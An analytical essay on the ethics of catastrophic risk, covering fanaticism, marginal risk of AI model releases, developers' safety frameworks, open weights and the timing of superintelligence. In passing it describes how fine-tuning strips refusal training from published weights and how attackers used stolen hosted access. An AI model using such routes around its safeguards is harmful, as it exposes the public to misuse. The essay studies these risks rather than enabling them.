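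Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Suppose you could give a million people an extra year of happy life for certain. Exchanging that for a 99 percent chance of ten million such years seems worthwhile. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 1,000 exchanges, each of which looks like an improvement, you have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of an unimaginably large gain, and otherwise nothing.

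Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory must respond in one of three uncomfortable ways. A "reckless" theory accepts the whole series, and so would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a greater one. A "timid" theory stops somewhere, and so may reject an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories deny that "better than" is transitive, which was also a way out of Norcross's chain from deaths to headaches. Francis's *Summary* of the paradox mentions an everyday case of timidity, somebody who runs out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops.

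Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) accepts the reckless answer because the alternatives seem worse to him. For example, one way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how much total value can count. How much a new benefit adds then depends on how close the world already is to the cap, and so on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant to whether we should fund a vaccine today.

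A simpler proposal is to ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. Selgelid's worst outcome has a 6 in 10,000 chance, so it would count. But suppose it could come from any of ten strains, each with a 0.6 in 10,000 chance of escaping. If officials considered each strain separately, they would ignore all ten, and the expected loss from the research would fall from 9.66 million to 8.16 million lives. Officials could avoid this by applying the threshold to the total chance of a disaster of a given size. They would still have to decide whether to count one laboratory, one country's laboratories or all the laboratories in the world.

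Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some objections to the moderate view apply only to crude versions of it, and that the more general ones also apply to fanaticism. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) concludes that a range of attitudes toward extreme risks is rational, but that the most sweeping versions of both fanaticism and its opposite are not. Tarsney's position seems the most defensible so far, though it doesn't give a government a single correct answer.

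These puzzles do not justify dismissing every warning about a rare catastrophe. Selgelid's 0.06 percent is about 1 in 1,700, far higher than the probability of most dangers safety regulators control. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about AI, since people who warn of an AI disaster usually think its probability is far from tiny. The doubts about fanaticism apply better to figures like Fouchier's, but even there, the chance that the calculation is wrong may make the probability too high to ignore.

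### Many decisions, and losses that end the series

The most practical defence of expected value is that people make many decisions, so their gains and losses tend to average out. Selgelid describes a game in which a player wins $7 if a die shows six and pays $1 otherwise. A player who rolls once will probably lose a dollar, but the average gain is 33 cents a roll, so a player who rolls a thousand times will almost certainly finish ahead, by about $333 on average. Repetition also makes attitudes to risk matter less. Buchak notes that people may disagree about whether to take a certain $4 or a single coin toss for $10 or nothing, but that nearly everyone would choose the coin toss if it came as a long series.

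The defence fails when a player can't afford to continue. In a second game, the player wins $20,001 if the die shows one to five and pays $100,000 if it shows six. The average gain is 83 cents per roll. Someone whose only asset is a $100,000 house has a 1 in 6 chance of losing it on the first roll, and would then be unable to play the later rolls that were supposed to make up for the loss.

Expected value becomes more misleading when a gamble that could end everything is repeated. Suppose a society can take a gamble every year that has a 99 percent chance of making it 10 percent richer and a 1 percent chance of destroying it. Each gamble raises expected wealth by 8.9 percent. After a hundred years of gambling, expected wealth is about 5,000 times its starting level, but the society has only a 37 percent chance of still existing. After 300 years, that chance is about 5 percent. Expected wealth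 keeps rising because the society grows ever richer in the shrinking share of possible futures where it survives.

Vaccine programmes come much closer to meeting the conditions for averaging, because they involve millions of separate doses and no single injury prevents the next decision. A pandemic that killed 2.5 billion people would change the circumstances of every later choice, even though it would not end human history. It would also be far too rare to average out, since a government would have to approve about 1,700 projects like Selgelid's before it could expect one.

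If ten laboratories studied the same virus to help control the same natural pandemic, their benefits would overlap, because each death can be prevented only once. Better control measures would prevent at most 6 million expected deaths, however many laboratories found them. The risks of release would still add up, and ten projects would cause about 14 million expected deaths even if the better measures were always available. The ten projects together would therefore fail the expected-value test badly, even though each passes when officials consider it alone.

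## Who gains and who is exposed when an AI model is released?

An AI company can largely choose who uses its model, whereas a virologist cannot choose who would catch an escaped virus. The company's choice mostly determines who gains from the model, but it has less effect on who is exposed, because one person's use of the model can harm other people.

### From restricted access to open weights

A company can keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, to itself, publish them, or choose something in between.

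| Release option | Who can use the model | What the company can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Stop at any time |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations | Monitor use and withdraw access |
| Public hosted service | Any customer, within safeguards | Monitor use, block requests, ban accounts, fix flaws, switch the model off |
| Controlled download | Approved users, on their own computers | Very little if somebody passes the weights on |
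| Open weights | Anybody | Publish an improved version, which users may ignore |

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*, it then suspended access to both after a directive from the US government. It later restored access. No government could have cut off access if Anthropic had published the models' weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can always publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

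Publishing weights also removes most safeguards. A hosted service can filter requests and answers, but people who run their own copy can leave the filters out. The model will still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo that, and even harmless further training can weaken it by accident. One skilled team can then publish the altered model for people who could not have altered it themselves. The most durable protection seems to be removing dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it, though a user can still supply the missing information. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced person could make it do.

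Developers can also release in stages. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises them to offer a hosted or restricted version first, and to publish weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. Z.AI similarly released its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and then to everyone. Staged release gives early warning of harms that show up within weeks, but misuse that takes a year to prepare would not appear in time.

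### Who receives the benefits

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in Science in October 2026, in which an AI system and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from a medical journal, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Patients of hospitals that buy such a system would gain first. People with no doctor nearby might gain more, but only if they can also get treatment.

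A month earlier, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The disease usually kills within a few years of diagnosis, so these patients have claims as strong as anyone's. But the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years even if the trial goes well.

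Neither benefit depends on publishing the weights of a general-purpose model. Insilico used its own specialised software, and a hospital can use a diagnostic system that runs on somebody else's computers. AI's general benefits are therefore weak evidence for any particular release. A release should get credit only for benefits that would not happen without it, which is the standard Lipsitch and Galvani wanted for virus experiments.

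People who never use a model can also gain from it. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credits AI with helping programmers find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of Linux, the software that runs most web servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Everybody whose bank or hospital relies on that software is a little safer.

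### Harm to people who never used a model

The same ability to find flaws helps attackers. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, recorded 166 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in April 2026, 303 in September, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. The victims include customers of shops, restaurants, an airline and a life insurer, most of whom had no part in any decision to release an AI model.

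Since April, the breaches have affected a cumulative 260 million people, about twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that the total counts many people more than once. The number of reports probably also overstates the number of attacks, because a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same incident. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, describes many of the breaches as thought to involve AI tools. That is a reasonable inference from the timing, but the regulator did not record how many attackers used AI.

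British evidence connects the attacks to AI more directly. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or with access to hosted models that resellers had obtained illegally. The NCSC did not estimate how much each contributed, so we cannot tell from its report whether keeping all weights private would have prevented the rise.

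The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is reassuring for an organisation with a competent security team, but less so for its customers, who can't make it update its software and usually learn of the weakness only after their data has been taken.

The concern with biological misuse is that a model could give dangerous expertise to people who lack it. There is no monthly count of incidents, so the evidence comes from tests of what models know and from expert judgment. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes an open letter from June 2026 that called on lawmakers to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep records of them. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic,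 whose companies' models are part of the reason for the request. Screening would protect the public whichever model an attacker used, including one that cannot be withdrawn after release.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for reducing the risks. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if current practices continued. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. At the American value of a statistical life, $100 billion corresponds to about 7,000 deaths, so a 10 percent chance of catastrophe doesn't mean a 10 percent chance of a million deaths.

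### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk an action adds to what would exist without it. Suppose the chance that somebody kills a million people in an act of mass harm is 1 in 1,000 each year before a company releases a new model, and 1.5 in 1,000 once the model is public. The marginal risk of the release is then 0.5 in 1,000 each year. This figure depends on what else is available.

| When the company decides | Yearly chance if it holds back | Yearly chance if it releases | Expected deaths added per year |
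|---|---|---|---|
| No similar model is public | 1.0 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 500 |
| A slightly weaker model is already public | 1.45 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 50 |
| A rival is 90 percent likely to release an equivalent model | 1.45 in 1,000 on average | 1.5 in 1,000 | 50 |

The model is equally dangerous in every row, but the harm the company could prevent by withholding it falls by nine-tenths. The added benefit of releasing it shrinks too. If the model would save 2,000 lives a year as the first of its kind, but a similar model already saves 1,800 of them, releasing it saves only 200 more. A company that compares its marginal risk with its total benefit counts lives that its rival's model would save anyway.

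The last row can mislead when two companies both rely on the same reasoning. If each thinks the other is 90 percent likely to release, each can correctly calculate, given that expectation, that its own release would add only 50 expected deaths. But if both release, together they add 500, and the two calculations account for only 100 of those.

Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds no more than 0.1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe, or 100 expected deaths a year. If five companies each release six models that add this much, every release passes, but the chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, and expected deaths rise by 3,000 a year. Each company compares its model with a world that earlier releases have already made more dangerous. Horton's repeated button presses work the same way. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to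 review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

Regulators' limits on individual risk would not rule this out. Even the 500 expected deaths in the first row, shared among 8 billion people, give each person about a 1 in 16 million chance of dying each year, well below the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable. The release would far exceed the British limit for societal risk, if that limit were extended to a million deaths. But the world already exceeded it before the release, so the limit does not help decide what one company should do.

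OpenAI faced this question before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical biological knowledge, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about as well as open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. By that comparison, publishing it added little risk, but this was partly because earlier releases had already spread so much of the knowledge. The best models on the test, some of them open, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

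### What the companies' frameworks allow

The large developers publish frameworks that set out when a model is too dangerous to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that crosses a "High" capability threshold, for instance by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, needs strong safeguards before release. A model that crosses a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike Britain's criterion for industrial accidents, it sets no maximum probability for such harm.

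For biological risk, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. This baseline stays the same when rivals release better models, so all 30 releases in the invented example would count. The drawback is that a company can be blamed for danger that would exist whether or not it acted.

Under a separate clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

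Other developers have made similar allowances. Since 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the ground that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. The third version, from February 2026, went further by presenting some of the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry rather than promises that Anthropic would keep alone. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said in 2025 that some of its measures might depend on other companies adopting them too. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same year, used a marginal test from the start, based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome.

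| Framework | Limits | Does it weigh benefits against risks? | Can a rival's release move the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Capability thresholds, with 2021 tools as the baseline for biology | Not when setting thresholds | Yes, on four conditions |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2026 | Capability thresholds tied to safeguards | No formal sum | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Critical capability levels" | A general aim of balancing safety with access and innovation | Yes, for some measures |
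| Meta, 2025 | Outcomes the model would uniquely enable | Yes, by judgment | In effect, since "uniquely" depends on what others offer |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026 | Red lines that suspend release | Yes, below the red lines | In part, through comparison with existing models |

The frameworks usually set a limit on risk and allow some freedom below it, much like the British approach to industrial risk. None requires a figure such as expected deaths, so none nets risks against benefits in the strict sense.

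One argument for a movable limit is that holding back may deprive patients and programmers of a useful model while protecting hardly anybody. But a movable limit also lets one careless company lower the standard for all the others, and each of them can truthfully say that its own adjustment made little difference. A chemical plant in Britain may not exceed the limits just because the plant next door has. If it could, the people living nearby would be exposed to two dangerous plants. AI companies likewise expose the same public to their models.

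Even a fixed limit is only as firm as the company's response when a model reaches it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at that point until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out stronger safeguards, and the company released the model. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the threshold made release more expensive but did not prevent it. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework. People outside the company have to trust its judgment that the safeguards are good enough, and they bear much of the harm if it is wrong.

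### One model with two levels of access

Since June 2026, Anthropic's approach has been to sell one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anybody can use Fable 5.2, whose safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Organisations that defend computer systems or do biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions in those fields.

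Limiting some capabilities to a smaller group of users lowers the chance that someone will misuse them. Suppose one user in a million would attempt mass harm if a model could help. A service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a programme with 10,000 members chosen at random would have a 1 percent chance of including one. But malicious people would be more likely than others to apply, so the programme still has to check applicants. Most of the specialised benefits, such as new drugs and repaired software, come from the smaller group anyway.

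The safeguards appear to limit ordinary users only modestly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. The burden falls mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the first safeguards, which took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, sometimes caught harmless requests. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent in August but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. If the earlier blocks prevented any harm, the public took on some extra risk so that researchers could work more freely, but if they mostly stopped harmless questions, almost everybody gained. Outsiders don't have the figures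 to tell which happened.

Vetting also affects who benefits. Anthropic's page on *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions an earlier extension of its security programme to about 150 organisations in more than fifteen of the world's roughly 195 countries. A well-known American laboratory can prove its credentials more easily than a small hospital in a poor country can. Some people also get past the checks, as the stolen and resold access that the NCSC described shows. Still, the company can close a resold account, and the split removes a good deal of risk for a fairly small loss of benefit. Like every option here, it gives the people exposed to the risk no chance to consent.

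### The case for open weights

Users of a hosted model depend on the company that runs it and on the government that regulates that company. The June suspension showed that a hosted model can be withdrawn in an emergency, but also that a foreign hospital could lose a tool it relies on because of a decision in Washington. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model would keep the model and would not have to send patients' records abroad.

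Tse and colleagues list several benefits that hosted access cannot fully provide. Communities can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect and run it where the internet is unreliable. Outside researchers can examine how the model works internally, which some safety research requires, and can check a developer's claims without its permission. Security teams can run the model on their own systems. New firms can build on it without the enormous cost of training one, which limits the power of the few leading companies.

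The comparison should also include concentrated power as a risk. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, power centralisation was one of five risks that experts gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A calculation that counts misuse of open weights but omits abuse of power by those who control closed models is therefore biased against releasing weights.

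Releasing a model's weights openly also satisfies Hansson's rule better than most alternatives do. Under that rule, exposure to a risk must be part of an equitable system that benefits the person exposed. A farmer in a poor country who could be harmed by misuse of a published model can at least use the model, or be treated at a clinic that uses it. By contrast, most of the people endangered by the ferret experiments would probably have received no vaccine.

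This argument has two weaknesses. First, the largest models need expensive computers, so many people in poor countries would still have to pay somebody to host them, even if the weights are free. Second, poorer countries may have weaker defences. Tse and colleagues make a society's resilience part of the threshold, so the same model can be acceptable in one place and too dangerous in another. But published weights reach every country at once. A developer that takes this seriously has to consider the least prepared country, just as a government that permits a type of virus experiment has to consider the least careful laboratory.

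These points favour publishing most models, since most add little danger, but they are much weaker for the few that would give attackers something they cannot already get. Delaying the release of such a model while programmers repair the flaws it can find may protect more people than immediate access would help.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

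Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of a general problem. Suppose N developers could each publish a similar model, and each wants to do so only if it would be good for the world. None of them knows the true value, V. Each has an estimate that differs from V by a random error. If V is negative, the chance that at least one developer mistakenly thinks it positive is

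P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is harmful with V = −1. A single developer then has a 16 percent chance of publishing by mistake. With four developers the chance that somebody publishes is about 50 percent, with ten it is 82 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. Nobody in this example is careless or greedy. The decision simply falls to whoever has made the largest error in the model's favour.

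Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to a group decision, or adjust their own judgment by asking what the model would be worth if their estimate were the most favourable of all. If good and bad projects are equally likely beforehand and estimates are as uncertain as the values themselves, each of four developers should publish only if its estimate is above 1 rather than 0. This lowers the chance that somebody publishes the harmful model from 50 to about 9 percent, but lowers it only from 99.9 to 94 percent for an equally beneficial model (V = +1).

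Real developers earn money and prestige from releases, so their errors probably lean towards optimism, which raises the chance of a mistaken release. But they also read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are linked, and twenty developers may amount to only a handful of independent judgments. This lowers the chance of a mistaken release. If all the errors were identical, it would stay at 16 percent however many developers there were.

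The strongest objection is that, historically, people who acted without society's approval have often done good, as *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues. The paper notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. AI developers have also been too cautious. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse, but the widespread harm it feared did not follow when it published the weights. Requiring every developer to agree to a release would let the most pessimistic one block a model that would help millions.

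The historical cases are mixed partly because many of the actions involved could be corrected. A developer that wrongly holds back a model's weights can publish them later, but publishing them can't be undone. This supports asking for wide agreement before publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, and leaving hosted releases to each company's judgment. Waiting also hurts people who would have used the open model in the meantime and have no hosted substitute.

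## Is a gamble on superintelligence fair to everyone it affects?

Publishing the weights of today's models mostly endangers some people while benefiting others. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would affect everyone at once. It might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill most people now alive, or it might kill everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters as severe as a permanent loss of human control.

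*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds that even a large risk of extinction is often worth taking for people alive today. The paper adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we do.

### A dangerous operation

Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares it to operating on a heart patient who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

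In the simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, new medicine holds everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 a year, so the average person has 1,400 years left. If it fails, everybody dies immediately. When the chance of failure is x, launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

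(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If success raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if those years were also twice as good.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In the paper's Appendix A, safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is then

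t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately.

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. A starting risk of 20 percent makes the expression in brackets 1.07, and the best wait is about 0.7 years. A starting risk of 50 percent gives about 9.4 years. Both launches happen when the risk has fallen to the same level, (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), or about 19 percent. Above that level, a little more waiting saves more expected life than it costs. These are the formula's results for other rates of progress:

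| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waits are longest when progress is fairly slow, because waiting gains little if progress is very slow and the work is soon done if progress is very fast.

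The death rate in this calculation is too high for the near future. A rate of 1/40 implies 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but 170,000 a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. People have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late in life, and the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent instead of 19. From a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait rises from eight months to almost eleven years.

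Bostrom then discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year, which lengthens the waits in the 10 percent row to 2.6 years from a starting risk of 20 percent and 11.3 years from 50 percent. If life after success is also twice as good, the first wait disappears and the second shrinks to 6.7 years. Another version uses a curve from health economics in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Without discounting, someone whose preferences followed that curve would accept a coin toss between dying immediately and having about two and a half times as many years left to live, a gamble most people would probably refuse.

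The most detailed models assume that researchers learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which the paper sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When safety tests are available, developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This plan requires a developer to leave a finished superintelligence unused while competitors catch up, and Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead.

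### The old, the sick and the young

The models treat the world's population as one person, but the best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose success adds 20 years to everyone's life and failure kills everyone immediately. A 75-year-old with ten years left gains if the risk of failure is below about 67 percent (20 ÷ 30), while a 20-year-old with sixty years left gains only if it is below 25 percent (20 ÷ 80). At a risk of 30 percent, the older person's expected remaining life rises from 10 years to 21, and the younger person's falls from 60 to 56. Adding the two together favors the launch, because the total rises by seven years.

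If success brings 1,400 years of life, these two people almost agree about whether to launch, since their limits are 99 and 96 percent, but they disagree about when. If the risk from superintelligence falls by 10 percent a year, and the two men die at HSE's yearly rates for British men of 60 (1 in 65) and 20 (1 in 1,100), the formula's threshold is about 12 percent for the older man and under 0.2 percent for the younger. The younger man's death rate is already close to the one success would give him, so he loses very little by waiting while he is young.

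Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but they still have fewer years left to live on average. Prioritarian weighting, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, would therefore favor a shorter wait.

That conclusion depends on who counts as worse off, and Bostrom considers four answers. The first is people with fewer years left, which gives the old more weight and favours an earlier launch. The second is people who have lived fewer years so far, which gives the young more weight and favours a later launch. Bostrom rejects this answer with an example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will each die at 30 without a drug, of which there is only one dose. It seems implausible that the younger patient has a stronger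 claim. The third is people with the shortest total lifespan. In rich countries these are people now around 80, so this answer also favours an earlier launch there. According to the fourth, a life is full at about 70 and later years add little. This would delay the launch considerably, but Bostrom suggests that it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

Prioritarian weighting can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on what is weighted. Suppose the 75-year-old and the 20-year-old would each gain 20 years. Netting their gains and losses makes any risk below 36 percent acceptable. Taking the square root of each person's expected remaining years raises the limit to 43 percent, because the older person then counts as worse off. Taking the square root of each person's whole lifespan in each possible outcome lowers it to 29 percent, because the worst result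 is then the younger person's death at 20.

The case for the poor also assumes that they would receive the new medicine. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more, but leaves that question aside. If only one person in eight got a 1,400-year life and the others kept their 40 years, launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 81 percent. But seven people in eight would face the same chance of death as the eighth and gain nothing, like the villager who never receives the H5N1 vaccine.

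### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers a different benefit, faster economic growth. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. In his model, society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the annual risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times average annual consumption, roughly $250,000 against $40,000, and this ratio rises as people grow richer.

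How soon it reaches ten depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and society should use the AI for only four and a half years, for a 57 percent gain in consumption and a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the average American should refuse the AI from the start for either value of γ.

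Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because they gain more from extra consumption. In the model, with γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, people who consume less than about $34,000 a year would want to continue, and those who consume more would want to stop. Most of the world's people are below that level. As with the value of a statistical life, however, poor people's willingness to take risks in the model partly reflects their inability to pay for safety.

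A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. In two columns, AI also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
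| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would make life only about a sixth better than an average American's life today, and ordinary growth would provide some of that anyway. Longer life can justify a larger risk because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". In both models, wealth alone justifies little risk of extinction unless γ is close to 1, so the case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on whether AI would let people live much longer.

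### Would success bring such long lives?

Nobody has shown that any technology can hold ageing back for centuries, but uncertainty about this changes the results less than one might expect. If a successful superintelligence had only a 1 percent chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, and otherwise left life expectancy at 40 years, the average after success would be 53.6 years. Under the simplest model, launching would then be worthwhile at any extinction risk below 25 percent. A small chance of an enormous benefit drives this result, as it does in the cases that lead philosophers to worry about fanaticism.

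A stronger objection is that ordinary medicine might find ways to slow ageing. If medicine had a 20 percent chance of bringing the same long lives without superintelligence, the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 78 percent. The effect on timing is larger. Bostrom calculates that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90 percent within five years, a launch fifty years from now might make sense, since most of them would live to see it. A government that accepts the case for speed therefore has an equally good reason to spend heavily on research into ageing.

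The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. They leave out futures in which a superintelligence or a few people who control it mistreat everyone else for a very long time.

### Killing some people to help others

A footnote in the paper says the chance of extinction can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Critics in online discussions point out that, in the simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies therefore has the same value as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would call the second option monstrous. The critics add that the first is worse if we care at all about the future, because it may leave no survivors to have children. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction and the death of 10 percent of the population as equal, and notes that many people do not.

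Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that killing people chosen by lot may differ morally from letting a technology advance, and that it produces very unequal outcomes, whereas extinction treats everyone alike. These differences are real, but the models do not measure them, so a government can't use them to judge how much each one matters. The equality argument also has the strange implication that a disaster is easier to justify if it kills everyone.

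Defenders of the gamble have a better argument if launching superintelligence improves each person's prospects. Each person could then accept the risk for their own sake, which is how Frick justifies a vaccine that fails at random. This argument can justify launching over never launching if the benefit is large and reaches everyone, but it doesn't justify launching now instead of in ten years, because a healthy 20-year-old would have better prospects by waiting.

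### People who do not yet exist

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* gave full weight to the future lives that extinction would prevent, and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. Bostrom leaves this impersonal perspective for future work.

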